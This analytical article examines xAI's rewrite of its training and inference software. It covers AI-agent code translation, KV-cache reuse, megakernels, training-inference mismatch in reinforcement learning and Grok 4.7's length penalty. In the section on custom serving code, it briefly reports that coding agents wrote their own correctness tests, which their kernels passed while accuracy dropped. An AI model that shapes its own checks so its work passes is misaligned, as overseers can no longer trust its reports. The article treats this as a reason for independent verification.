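Until recently, the main objection to replacing JAX would have been the time needed to write the code, but that is changing quickly. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, had 535,496 lines of code in Zig, a language that, like C, leaves memory management to the programmer. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) described having about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude translate it into Rust in 11 days for around $165,000. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do it by hand.

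Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells Claude, but there is outside evidence that the result works. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files from the new Bun in the installed program of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

xAI seems to have used agents as well. SemiAnalysis joked that the company would "vibe code" its framework with Grok Build, xAI's coding agent. Vibe coding means letting an AI write software with little human checking, and the post doesn't show how much of the stack Grok Build wrote or how closely engineers reviewed it.

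Bun was easier to rewrite in one important way, because Sumner wanted the new program to behave exactly like the old one and had a test suite with more than a million checks to verify that it did. Separate copies of Claude also reviewed each change and were told to assume it was wrong. xAI could use its JAX code as a reference for the arithmetic, but it also wanted a different schedule, different communication and much higher speed on a very large cluster. Agents can write many versions of a kernel and time them on a few GPUs, but testing a schedule on 220,000 GPUs means taking those GPUs away from training.

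The two projects also moved in opposite directions on memory safety. Many of Bun's old crashes came from code that used memory after releasing it, or released it twice. Sumner considered C++ but chose Rust because its compiler rejects most such mistakes, whereas C and C++ allow them. The risk is smaller for xAI than it was for Bun, because a training program can reserve all its memory at the start and keep it until the end, as Costello advises. Bun had to combine manually managed memory with memory that JavaScript cleans up automatically.

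Tests didn't catch everything even for Bun. Sumner counted 19 known regressions, all since fixed, and most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, an internal check also updated a list of files. Zig ran the check in every version of the program, but Rust removed it from the version that users received, so the list was no longer updated there. Bun's users noticed because a feature broke. A similar mistake in training software might produce a slightly worse model without slowing the run, and engineers could spend weeks looking for the fault in the data.

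## What replacing SGLang can gain when the model answers

xAI trains each Grok model once but runs it for every question, so slow serving software costs the company money for as long as the model is in use. xAI had relied on SGLang for this work since at least early 2025, when PyTorch's blog named it as the program behind Grok 3. xAI's *Grok 2*, the download page for an older model's parameters, also gives instructions for running that model on SGLang.

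Better serving software can make each answer arrive sooner or let each GPU serve more users at once. A change that improves one often doesn't improve the other.

### One request through a server

The earlier question about the second-largest number in a list joins a queue. A scheduler running on the server's CPU determines when the GPUs have room for it.

The GPUs then process all the tokens of the prompt together, a step called prefill. In each layer, the model calculates two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process a later token, the model compares it with all the earlier keys and mixes the earlier values according to how well their keys match. A token's key and value depend only on the text up to that point, so they never change, and the server stores them in GPU memory in the key-value cache. Without the cache, it would have to reprocess the whole conversation for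 every new token.

The cache can get very large:

cache size = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, which are parallel copies of the comparison. For every token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, that comes to about 131 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 13 gigabytes, nearly as much as the 16 gigabytes the model itself takes up.

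After prefill, the model begins decoding. It produces one token, adds that token's keys and values to the cache, and starts on the next. A 300-token answer takes about 300 passes through the model, unless the server uses a shortcut such as guessing several tokens ahead and checking them in one pass.

Servers decode for many users at once. Early programs put requests into fixed groups and waited for the longest answer in each group to finish before starting the next group. With continuous batching, the scheduler can change the group after every token. If one answer is 20 tokens long and another is 2,000, a waiting request gets the first one's place after 20 steps.

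### Reusing the cache when prompts share a beginning

Many requests begin with the same text, so they can share the part of the cache that covers it. Grok Bot sessions probably all start with similar instructions and tool descriptions, and an agent usually sends its whole history back to the model after each command.

SGLang handles this with RadixAttention, introduced in the paper *SGLang* (2023). The server keeps the cache after a request ends and stores it in a radix tree, where each branch holds a sequence of tokens. Two conversations with the same instructions share a branch until their text differs. When a new request arrives, the server follows the tree as far as the text matches and processes only the rest. When memory runs out, it deletes the least recently used branch ends first, so the shared openings stay cached longest.

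The scheduler also improves reuse by taking the requests with the longest match first. On a busy server, a request that matches nothing could wait indefinitely, and the developers left that problem for later work.

In its developers' tests, SGLang completed up to 6.4 times as many tasks per second as the other programs of the time. The gains were large when prompts shared long openings and answers were short, but there was almost no gain in chats with answers of 256 to 512 tokens. These results are now out of date. Even then, the developers had to test against an older version of vLLM, SGLang's main open-source rival, because the latest version already included part of RadixAttention as an experimental option.

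Reuse has become much more important since then. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reported that agents now dominate serving traffic, with more than 95% of prompt tokens coming from the cache. *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) described a set of recorded coding sessions in which the median prompt had 140,000 tokens and the server could in theory find 99.2% of them in the cache.

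For a prompt like that, the server has about 1,100 tokens left to process. If a flaw in xAI's new software lowered the cached share to 95%, the server would have 7,000 left, more than six times as many. For Grok Bot, a weaker cache could easily cancel out the benefit of faster code elsewhere.

### Why memory limits the speed

During prefill, a GPU can read a parameter from memory once and use it for many tokens, so the chip's arithmetic rate usually sets the pace. When it decodes for a single user, it reads the parameter, does one multiplication and one addition with it, and moves on. The chip could do hundreds of operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so most of its arithmetic units are idle. (Its MFU would look terrible even with perfect software.) The limit is memory bandwidth, the amount of data the memory can deliver per second:

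minimum time per token = bytes read per token ÷ memory bandwidth

A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs can read 64 terabytes per second in total, according to Shan and colleagues. If a model had 100 GB of active weights (the parameters it uses for any one token), reading them would take 100 ÷ 64,000 seconds, or about 1.6 milliseconds. That would limit the server to at most 640 tokens per second, if we ignore the cache.

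Suppose the serving software adds 1 millisecond to every step, during which the GPUs do nothing. The step then takes 2.6 milliseconds instead of 1.6, so removing the delay makes it about 1.6 times faster. But if the software already does that work while the GPUs read the weights, the step already takes 1.6 milliseconds, and removing the work saves no time.

Real Grok steps seem to be much longer than this. Grok 4.6 appears to produce about 70 tokens per second, or one every 14 milliseconds, according to listings by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Saving 1 millisecond per token would raise that to about 75 tokens per second, and xAI would have to save 7 milliseconds to double the speed.

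The steps are probably long because each GPU serves many users. The server can read the weights once for all of them, which makes each token cheaper, but it also has to read every user's cache and every expert that any of them needs. In one configuration that Shan and colleagues measured, raising the speed for each user from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut each GPU's total output from about 5,900 tokens per second to 200. xAI could therefore make Grok faster without new software by putting fewer users on each GPU, if it were willing to pay for more GPUs.

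### What custom code can still remove

SGLang and vLLM normally run a separate kernel for each operation in the model. *ForgeMegakernel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 280 to 448 kernel launches per token on an H100. Each launch adds time because the CPU has to issue it, the GPU has to start and wind down the kernel, and the next kernel can't begin until the slowest part of the GPU has finished. Kernels also pass their results to one another through memory.

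A programmer working on one model and one chip can reduce all of these overheads. Fused kernels, which merge steps as XLA does in training, need fewer launches and keep intermediate results on the chip. The programmer can also divide the work to suit the exact size of the model's layers, and schedule data transfers for a particular type of server.

SGLang and its rivals have already cut much of the delay the processor adds. With CUDA graphs, the software records a sequence of GPU launches once and replays it with a single command. With overlapped scheduling, the processor prepares the next batch while the GPUs work on the current one. As with JAX, the heavy calculations run in compiled code, so translating SGLang's Python into C++ speeds up only a small part of the work, and users won't notice the difference if that part already runs while the GPUs are busy.

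An SGLang update from December 2025 shows how easily such gains can be misread. SemiAnalysis' *SGLang 0.5.6 on B200 DeepSeek R1 FP4* reported that total throughput with four simultaneous users rose from 508 to 907 tokens per second per GPU on the same hardware, and attributed the gain to less Python and launch work during decoding. But the time per output token stayed at 9.2 milliseconds, so the saving must have come from somewhere else, most likely a shorter wait before the first token.

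A megakernel runs the whole decoding step as one kernel, which removes the time the GPU still spends starting and stopping kernels when CUDA graphs are used. Li and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 write 14 megakernels for models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters. On one H100, the megakernels were 1.10 to 1.61 times as fast as SGLang, with a geometric mean of 1.21.

The gains were smaller in a working SGLang server, between 3% and 28%, and the largest model gained the least. The megakernels saved 0.2 to 0.4 milliseconds per token on small and large models alike, which is a much smaller share of the time when a token takes 14 milliseconds than when it takes 1.4.

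A large model's decoding steps can also be short if many GPUs share the reading of its weights and the server handles only one user. Shan and colleagues reported that TileRT, a program that compiles a model's whole decoding step into one kernel, reached 494 tokens per second on GLM-5, a 744-billion-parameter model. The best conventional result was 136 with the same 8-bit numbers that TileRT used, or 256 with 4-bit numbers. At 8 bits, generating each token requires reading about 42 GB, so the server's memory bandwidth would allow some 1,500 tokens per second, about three times what TileRT reached.

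This speed is expensive, because TileRT handles only one request at a time on each eight-GPU server. On longer prompts, it processed 160 tokens per second per GPU, while a conventional system handling 12 requests at once processed about 240. Xiaomi and Z.ai use TileRT for high-speed versions of their models. xAI could do the same for a premium version of Grok, but this kind of megakernel would make ordinary chatbot traffic more expensive to serve.

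Both projects kept a general serving program. Li and colleagues installed their kernels inside SGLang, and TileRT leaves queueing, prefill and cache reuse to vLLM. xAI could have tried the same approach before replacing SGLang entirely.

### A private program against a shared one

By using its own serving program, xAI gives up a lot of free work. vLLM's *Release v0.28.0* alone contained 584 code changes from 270 people, 76 of them new contributors. SGLang has similar backing. LMSYS's conference programme, *SGLang Summit 2026*, lists Google, Nvidia, Meta and AMD among the sponsors. The conference opened two days after Musk announced that xAI had dropped SGLang.

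SGLang is also improving quickly on the type of chip xAI uses. In April 2026 it ran DeepSeek-V4 Pro on GB300s at about 2,200 tokens per second per GPU. PyTorch reported about 11,200 by June, at roughly 50 tokens per second for each user. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters (LMSYS, 2026), which makes it similar in size to Grok 4.6. A private program three times as fast as SGLang in April would have been well behind by June if it had not improved.

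Some of those improvements were specific to DeepSeek's design, though, and wouldn't have helped Grok. xAI also has no use for SGLang's code for other companies' models. Its engineers can change Grok and its server together without waiting for outside maintainers to accept the changes, and they can keep unreleased features secret.

The drawback is that a program fitted closely to one model must be reworked when the model's design changes. Shan and colleagues warned that a new attention method or a new way of choosing experts invalidates much of a megakernel's schedule. TileRT's public version supported only a few models for this reason. A company that wants to release a new model every month would have to do this work often, unless its designs change very little.

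Coding agents make the work cheaper, but they need close supervision. When Li and colleagues gave an agent only a simple prompt, it produced a working megakernel in all five trials, but each was slower than SGLang. The successful system gave the agent detailed milestones and typically took about 48 rounds of editing and measurement per kernel. In another experiment, agents wrote their own correctness tests. Their kernels passed, but accuracy on a set of maths word problems was 1.5 to 5 percentage points lower than with SGLang. xAI would therefore need checks that the agent writing the code cannot alter.

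On 20 October, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, the program it uses to run its own large-scale services, with support for both Nvidia and Huawei chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips*, 2026). If xAI published its code too, outsiders could test it directly and help to fix it.

### What an outsider can measure

Anyone with API access can time Grok's answers and compare the speed with that of earlier models. Wallstreetcn's *马斯克Grok重回牌桌！新模型性能追平Opus更快还更省，Token直接砍到1/4* (2026) reported in July that Grok 4.5's top speed was 80 tokens per second and that faster inference software, not yet live, might double it. Grok 4.6 was no faster, and SpaceXAI offered Grok 4.7 at the same speed, so the doubling had not reached customers by September. If it arrives with Grok 4.8, testers should see roughly 140 to 160 tokens per second.

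| Measure | Baseline | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the answer begins | 5.33 seconds for Grok 4.5 | Length of reasoning, prompt length, queues |
| Output speed | About 73 tokens per second for Grok 4.5 and 70 for Grok 4.6 | Newer chips, fewer users per GPU, fewer active parameters |
| Price per million tokens | $2 for input and $6 for output, from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.7 | Competition, willingness to lose money |
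| Failed requests | No good public baseline | Demand, network faults |

The times and speeds in the table come from Artificial Analysis and shouldn't be mixed with results from other testers. For example, Osmani's *Notes on Grok 4.5* cites a community test in which the same model produced about 110 tokens per second. Artificial Analysis divides output tokens by the request's total duration, including the initial wait, so a slow start lowers its figure even if the tokens then arrive quickly. Its time to the first answer token also includes any hidden reasoning, so a model that reasons less would seem more responsive on the same software.

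Price is weaker evidence than speed, because xAI can cut prices for commercial reasons or leave them unchanged when its costs fall. The charge for cached input is a little more informative. *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that xAI raised this charge from $0.30 to $0.50 per million tokens with Grok 4.6 without changing its main prices. A large cut in it might mean that the new software stores or retrieves cached text more cheaply.

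Failures need closer watching than usual just after a rewrite. Design for Online's *xAI*, a directory page, listed 100% average uptime for the older Grok 4.1 Fast, but uptime doesn't measure how often answers stop halfway or contain damaged text. A tester could send the same few thousand requests to Grok 4.7 and Grok 4.8 every day, at busy and quiet times, and count the errors, cut-off answers and unusually long waits.

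The clearest test of the new software's speed would use an old model. If xAI moved Grok 4.7 to the new software and the model's speed doubled overnight, with the same answers and price, the software would be a likely cause, though xAI could also have added GPUs. A speedup in Grok 4.8 would be harder to attribute to the software because the model is also new, and some requests might go to the fast variant that Musk described in October.

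## Running reinforcement learning on the rewritten software

The inference software also generates the sampled attempts in RL, so making it faster could speed up Grok 4.8's training as well as its answers. But the software can also ruin the training, because RL relies on the inference and training programs calculating nearly identical probabilities for the same text, and Musk says xAI has just rewritten both.

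### One RL cycle

SemiAnalysis describes RL as a cycle of four steps:

1. The inference program generates several attempts at each task.
2. A test environment scores them.
3. The training program calculates a change to each parameter and applies it.
4. The training program sends the new parameters to the inference machines, which start on the next attempts.

The fourth step moves a lot of data. One of the 800-gigabit network cards in xAI's cluster would need 50 seconds to deliver a copy of Grok 4.8's five terabytes of parameters. Splitting the copy over many cards is much faster. In *RLAX* (2025), a system for Google's TPUs, the trainer sends new parameters to a separate server, and the inference machines fetch the latest set from there.

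On agent tasks, generation is usually the slowest step. The training program receives a finished attempt and can process all its tokens together, but the inference program has to produce them one after another. At the 70 tokens per second that testers measured for Grok 4.6, an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes about 24 minutes, plus the time the agent's commands take to run. SpaceXAI weighted the RL tasks for Grok 4.7 toward problems that take many hours.

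If the trainer waits for a whole batch of attempts, most of the GPUs sit idle while the slowest attempt finishes. Throwing away the slow attempts would save time, but it would also teach the model to prefer short ones. Many systems therefore have the inference machines start new attempts while the trainer works on finished ones.

The drawback is that the trainer then learns from attempts by an older version of the model. Marek and Ryabinin note in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that some coding tasks finish in minutes while others last hours or days. A long attempt can contain tokens from several versions of the model.

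### What faster generation does for the whole cycle

When the stages run one after another, a faster inference program shortens only its own part:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − g) + g ÷ s)

Here g is the share of the cycle that generation takes, and s is how many times faster generation becomes. If generation takes 70% of the cycle and becomes three times faster, the new cycle takes 0.30 + 0.70 ÷ 3, or 53%, of the old time, which makes it about 1.9 times faster. Even if generation took no time, the cycle would be only 3.3 times faster.

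Generation can take less than 70% of the time. *IsoExec* (Jiang, 2026) reports timings for RL on maths problems with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on eight H100 GPUs. The average cycle took 1,225 seconds, including 591 for generation and 499 for training. Tripling the speed of generation there would make the cycle about 1.5 times faster.

Suppose instead that the stages overlap, with 70% of the GPUs generating and 30% training, and that the two groups take equally long. Tripling the speed of generation then gains nothing at first, because training still takes as long as before. xAI would have to move GPUs from generation to training until about 44% of them generate, and the overall speedup would again be 1.9 times.

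PyTorch's *torch.compile for TorchTitan RL* (2026) gives an example of a large gain shrinking in this way. Generation time fell from 262 seconds to 5.4 (48 times faster) and training time from 157 seconds to 17.1 (nine times faster), but RL as a whole became only six times faster. If the stages ran in sequence, about 57 seconds of other, unchanged work would explain the difference. The engineers kept Python and removed its overhead with CUDA graphs and a compiler. Their example model has only 0.6 billion parameters, and such overhead is unusually large for a model that small.

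### Why two programs disagree about one model

The inference program picks each token according to the probabilities it calculates. The training program later recalculates the probabilities of those tokens to work out the update. Both programs use the same parameters, but their results differ slightly, and this difference is called the training-inference mismatch.

Much of it comes from rounding. Marek and Ryabinin give an example in a 4-bit number format that can store 2 and 3 but nothing in between. Adding 0.5 and 0.5 and then 2 gives 3. Adding 0.5 to 2 first gives 2.5, which rounds to 2, and adding the other 0.5 gives 2 again. Rounding errors in 16-bit formats are much smaller, but a large model does billions of additions per token, and different kernels do them in different orders.

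Even a single program changes the order. SGLang chooses its kernels partly by how many requests it is handling. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only the load changed SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. When a trainer recalculated the probabilities of sampled tokens, between 1% and 48% of the probabilities matched exactly.

For a whole attempt, the mismatch is the product of the ratios for its tokens:

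ratio = (p₁ ÷ q₁) × (p₂ ÷ q₂) × … × (pₙ ÷ qₙ)

Each p is the training program's probability for a token, and each q is the inference program's. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the errors add. Suppose each token's log probability has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01, or about 1% of the probability. Over n tokens, the standard deviation of the log ratio is 0.01 × √n. For 10,000 tokens that is 1, so an error of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the ratio by about 2.7. For 100,000 tokens it is about 3.2, a factor of about 24.

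Real errors are less even than this, with most tiny and a few large. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026), the average gap in each batch was small, but the largest gap came close to 1, which is a factor of 2.7 on one token. In one sentence by the model Qwen3-8B, the inference program continued "The problem states" with "that", while the training program gave the highest probability to a colon and a new line.

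The largest errors tend to occur in models with experts. A rounding error can change which expert is chosen, and from then on the two programs use different parameters. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that rounding alone explained the many small errors, while differences in the choice of experts greatly increased the number of large ones. If Grok 4.8 uses experts, as many models of its size do, it has the same weakness.

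### How the errors build up

RL can fail because of rounding errors, even though SFT works well on text from an entirely different model. Marek and Ryabinin explain this with a case in which every attempt earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. If the training and inference programs compute the same probabilities, the updates average out to zero. If they don't, the average update moves the training program's probabilities toward the inference program's. The training program then sends its new parameters to the inference program, which adds its usual error again, and the next update moves the probabilities further in the same direction. In SFT, the example answers stay fixed, so the error doesn't build up.

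The best evidence that mismatched probabilities between the inference program and the trainer can wreck a run comes from *Diagnosing*, which introduces VeXact, an inference program that matches its trainer's probabilities exactly. The study trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on maths twice, once with VeXact and once with vLLM, and changed nothing else. The vLLM run improved at first, but after step 280 its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 and its score on a maths competition fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving, reaching a reward of 0.753 and a competition score of 0.534.

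The cloud company Fireworks AI saw a faster collapse in its test on a GLM model. Near step 20, the mismatched run's reward fell from about 0.9 to under 0.2, while a run with matching programs did not collapse. Fireworks AI sells the matching software, so it had a reason to choose a task that showed a large difference.

Other runs have worked despite a mismatch. Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-30B-A3B for 800 steps with an inference program that used 8-bit numbers, and training stayed stable without any correction. When they also stored the key-value cache in 4-bit numbers, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps. Jiang removed nearly all of the mismatch and saw no clear gain in reward over 50 steps.

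These results fit together if the error accumulates. A small mismatch may take hundreds or thousands of steps to do visible damage, so a 50-step test could end too early to show it. The rising scores Musk reported for Grok 4.8 don't rule out a mismatch, because scores in the failed vLLM run also rose for 280 steps. However, these experiments all used models far smaller than 2.5 trillion parameters, and most of the tasks were maths problems, which are much shorter than Grok Bot's work.

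### Correcting the mismatch, or removing it

One remedy, called importance correction, adjusts the update without changing either program. The trainer multiplies each token's contribution by the probability the training program gives the token, divided by the probability the inference program gave it. If the inference program gave a token a probability of 25% and the training program gives it 20%, the token counts for 0.8 of its normal weight. On average this cancels the error for that token. But if the inference program gave it 0.02% and the training program gives it 2%, the token counts for 100 times its normal weight, and one such token can dominate an update.

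Developers therefore cap the ratio or drop tokens with extreme ratios. Yu and colleagues compared several versions on three models, and also tried FP16, a more precise number format. They trained each model on school maths and averaged its accuracy over five maths tests:

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 28.9% | 35.2% | 67.8% |
| RL with no correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
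| Exact ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Ratio with a fixed cap | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Tokens with extreme ratios dropped | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| FP16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Cap that tightens for likely tokens | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

The last method, Yu and colleagues' own, caps the ratio at about 3.1 for a token with a probability of 10% and about 1.2 for one with a probability of 90%, since a large ratio on a likely token is a stronger sign that something has gone wrong. It did best on all three models, but many of the gaps were small. Repeating a run with a different random seed often changed the average by half a point or more.

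Using more precise numbers reduces the rounding differences that cause the mismatch. Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. In FP16, also a 16-bit format, it is about 1.001. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that switching both programs to FP16 made the mismatch over whole answers about 24 times smaller. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, uncorrected BF16 runs peaked at 73% or 84% training accuracy, depending on the software, and then collapsed. FP16 runs reached 99%. The only corrected BF16 method that stayed stable reached 95%.

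Yu and colleagues gained almost nothing from FP16, as the table shows. Greater precision makes the two programs less likely to choose different experts but doesn't guarantee a match, which may explain part of the difference. FP16 also can't store numbers above about 65,000, and Qi and colleagues expect this to cause difficulties in very large models. They also tried 32-bit inference with BF16 training, which was stable but made generation nearly three times slower, enough to cancel the threefold gain in the earlier calculation.

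A developer can also make both programs do the same additions in the same order. This needs batch-invariant kernels, which give a request the same result whatever other requests share the GPU. Early versions were slow. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes an exact match on Qwen3 1.7B that raised the reward over 100 steps but made the run 2.4 times slower. Later systems cost much less:

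- verl's *Full Determinism for Reproducible RL Training* puts the typical loss at 10% to 30% of throughput, and more if another model does the scoring.
- Jiang's cycles took 25% longer.
- Xin and colleagues needed 3% more time per generated token and up to 18% more per cycle. Their run stayed stable where one with SGLang's normal settings collapsed.

DeepSeek built matching kernels for pretraining, later training and inference, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes their overhead as minimal. Qi and colleagues estimate that the extra calculation for importance correction adds about 25% to the compute needed for training in common implementations. A good set of matching kernels could now take less compute than correcting the mismatch afterwards.

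### Does a single codebase solve the problem?

Musk's rewrite could help here. When a company takes its inference and training programs from different projects, a change to either can break the match between them. vLLM's engineers called their own setup fragile for this reason, because it used two copies of the model's code. xAI now controls both programs and can build them from the same kernels. Users would also benefit from a match, because they would get exactly the probabilities that RL had trained. Otherwise, RL improves the model as the training program runs it, but users get the model as the inference program runs it.

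But sharing a C++ codebase wouldn't by itself make xAI's training and inference numbers match, and the mismatch could still be serious. Inference handles one new token per request at a time and training handles thousands, so the fastest kernel for one is rarely the fastest for the other. Xin and colleagues point out that if a server processes 100 tokens together and then generates 50 more, it groups its additions differently from a trainer that processes all 150 together. The two programs also spread the model over different numbers of GPUs, and a company may serve users with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers to save money.

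To remove the mismatch between the two programs, xAI would have to use the same number formats, order of additions and choice of experts in both, and accept some loss of speed. That conflicts with fitting each kernel as closely as possible to its job, which was the main attraction of the rewrite. EconoTimes and 快科技 don't report which of the two xAI chose. Attempts from older versions of the model would still be a problem, because they come from different parameters, which no kernel can correct for.

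xAI could have had some of this without leaving SGLang. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced a mode in which two RL runs on Qwen3-8B produced identical curves. Being repeatable isn't the same as matching the trainer, since a program can give the same slightly different answer every time. But Xin and colleagues got an exact match with SGLang's scheduler and cache still in place, by changing its kernels and how it selects them.

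Shared code also hides certain mistakes. If two separately written programs produce different results, engineers know that at least one is wrong. But if both programs use the same faulty kernel, their results match and the ratio is exactly 1, even though the fault makes the model worse. xAI can catch such a fault only by comparing the new software with something independent, and the old JAX and SGLang system is the obvious choice.

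### Checking the new software against the old

Engineers can start with the checks that take the least work, giving each new operation the same inputs as the old one and comparing both results with a slower, high-precision calculation. Rounding causes small differences nearly everywhere, while a fault tends to cause large ones for inputs of particular sizes or with extreme values. Marek and Ryabinin cite an August 2026 fix to how FlashInfer, a library of inference kernels, handles very negative inputs to the attention calculation.

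Training operations need a second test, because each one also has to calculate derivatives. Engineers can change an input slightly and check whether the output changes by the amount the derivative predicts. If the derivative is wrong, the model gives answers that look normal but learns slowly or not at all.

Nobody can test every case. Xin and colleagues counted 18,472 configurations of one attention library and estimated that measuring each of them once would take a four-GPU machine 4.8 days. Jiang's system avoids this problem by installing a kernel only at GPU counts that engineers have verified.

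Next, engineers can run the whole model on the same text in both systems and compare the probabilities token by token. They should check the largest differences as well as the average, and repeat the test with different batch sizes, prompt lengths and amounts of cached text. A difference that appears only on a busy server probably comes from kernel selection. A large difference from the start suggests the software has loaded the parameters wrongly. Patronus AI's *Getting GLM-5.2 NVFP4 Post-Training Off the Ground* describes such a case, in which the software gave every GPU the same block of experts and reported no error. If the probabilities match at first but differ more with each update, the inference machines may not be receiving all of the new parameters.

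Short training runs test the complete cycle. For one such test, Qi and colleagues had a small model attempt each problem in a maths collection 40 times and kept the 1,460 problems that it solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Since the model already solves each of these some of the time, a sound RL system should raise its success rate on them above 95%. If the reward levels off well below that, the method or the software is probably at fault. A growing mismatch is another warning, and *Beyond Precision* (2026) identifies a sudden increase in answer length as an early sign of instability.

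The last check is a long run on both systems from the same starting model, with the same tasks and settings. A short run can miss a subtle fault in the new system, because its reward may match the old system's for hundreds of steps before falling. A standard measure of how far each update moves the model may also miss the fault. In one VeXact comparison, that measure looked normal for 700 steps while the reward was already dropping. Engineers should therefore also test saved checkpoints on tasks outside the training set, using both inference programs. If a checkpoint scores well on one program and badly on the other, RL has adapted the model to the numerical errors of the first.

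Running this comparison with a 2.5-trillion-parameter model would be expensive, so xAI would probably use a smaller Grok. It has not published such a comparison.

### Why Grok 4.7 gave up early

Software that passes all these checks can still train a model badly. Grok 4.7 is a likely example, since Musk suspected that its RL penalty for long answers was too strong, as 鞭牛士Bianews reported. Developers use such penalties because long answers cost money and keep users waiting. xAI hasn't published its formula, but a simple one shows how a penalty can make a model give up:

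reward = score − λ × (tokens ÷ 1,000)

The score is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With invented but plausible success rates, the average rewards are:

| Task and behaviour | Tokens | Success rate | Reward if λ = 0.005 | Reward if λ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard task, quick guess | 2,000 | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Hard task, long attempt | 40,000 | 60% | 0.40 | −0.20 |
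| Easy task, no checking | 2,000 | 95% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Easy task, with checking | 4,000 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.90 |

With the weak penalty, RL favours long attempts at the hard task and checking the work on the easy one. It favours quick guesses at the hard task and no checking on the easy one when the penalty is strong, even though both make the model less accurate. IT之家 reported both faults in Grok 4.7.

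The effect is worse on tasks that the model can't yet solve. If a quick attempt and a long one both fail, the strong penalty gives them rewards of −0.04 and −0.80. Subtracting the average, as RL commonly does, turns these into +0.38 and −0.38, so the update teaches the model to fail faster. Applying the penalty only to correct attempts would avoid this. On the table's hard task, this change would also give the long attempt a slightly higher score than the quick one, 0.12 against 0.10, even at λ = 0.02.

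xAI seems to have fixed most of the problem before the release. SpaceXAI describes the finished Grok 4.7 as working longer on difficult tasks and checking itself more carefully, and its published score on a test of multi-hour terminal work was 38.0%, up from 20.3% for Grok 4.6. The larger base model probably contributed too.

Faster software would not have prevented the fault, because the penalty is based on tokens, not seconds. The model would have learned to give up just as thoroughly, in less time. Faster software would shorten the repair, however. If correcting the behaviour took ten days of further RL, a cycle 1.9 times faster would cut that to a little over five. Using less compute time to generate tokens would also give xAI less reason to set a heavy penalty.

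## Cleaning the fine-tuning data and the claimed feedback loop

RL starts with the habits the model learned in SFT, so faults in the example answers can persist after SFT ends. EconoTimes's account of Musk's November statement doesn't make clear whether he blamed Grok 4.8's delay on the revision of these examples as well as on the software rewrite. The account also doesn't describe what was wrong with the old examples, how many xAI changed, or how it changed them.

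Work on the fine-tuning data could easily have added weeks. If a team finds a fault in the examples after RL has begun, it must either restart RL from a corrected model or try to use rewards to correct the behavior the model learned from them.

Writing new examples takes much less time than finding out what is wrong with the existing ones and whether the new ones are better. If xAI wanted a million trajectories of 50,000 tokens each, 10,000 GPUs generating 1,000 tokens per second each could produce all 50 billion tokens in about an hour and a half. The agents would also have to wait for their tools, and engineers would throw many attempts away, but even ten times as much text would take less than a day of computing.

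### What Musk has said about a feedback loop

EconoTimes paraphrases Musk throughout and mentions no feedback loop in the data for Grok 4.8. Musk had described one in June 2025, when he wrote on X that xAI would use its next model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and would then retrain on the result. He complained that models trained on uncorrected data contained far too much garbage.

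Musk's idea was that a better model cleans the data, and the cleaner data produce a better model. But the same loop can make models worse if each one adds mistakes to the data and the next one learns them. The outcome depends on whether the checks between generations remove errors faster than the models introduce them. Musk's post was about pretraining text, so it is only indirect evidence of what xAI does with SFT examples.

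Grok has learned from other companies' models too. Musk testified in a California federal court that xAI had used OpenAI's models to improve its own, according to the newsletter *Musk Admits xAI Trained Grok on OpenAI Models*, which cites The Verge. A model can also pick up faults from another model's output by accident. In December 2023 Grok refused a user's request on the grounds that it went against OpenAI's policy. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said the web was full of ChatGPT's output and some of it had ended up in Grok's training data.

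### How xAI made the examples for Grok 4.6

xAI has documented one turn of such a loop, in which Grok 4.5 regenerated the SFT trajectories for Grok 4.6 and model-based checks filtered them. The word "regenerate" in SpaceXAI's release note suggests that xAI kept the tasks, discarded the old records of how a model had done them, and had Grok 4.5 do them again. xAI also varied the agent harness and the reasoning effort, which helps because a model that has seen only one harness may learn its particular commands instead of how to do the task.

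The release note omits the number of examples, the share that the checks rejected, which model did the checking, and whether people reviewed any of the examples. Latent Space reproduced the three paragraphs in full and called them the only training disclosure for Grok 4.6.

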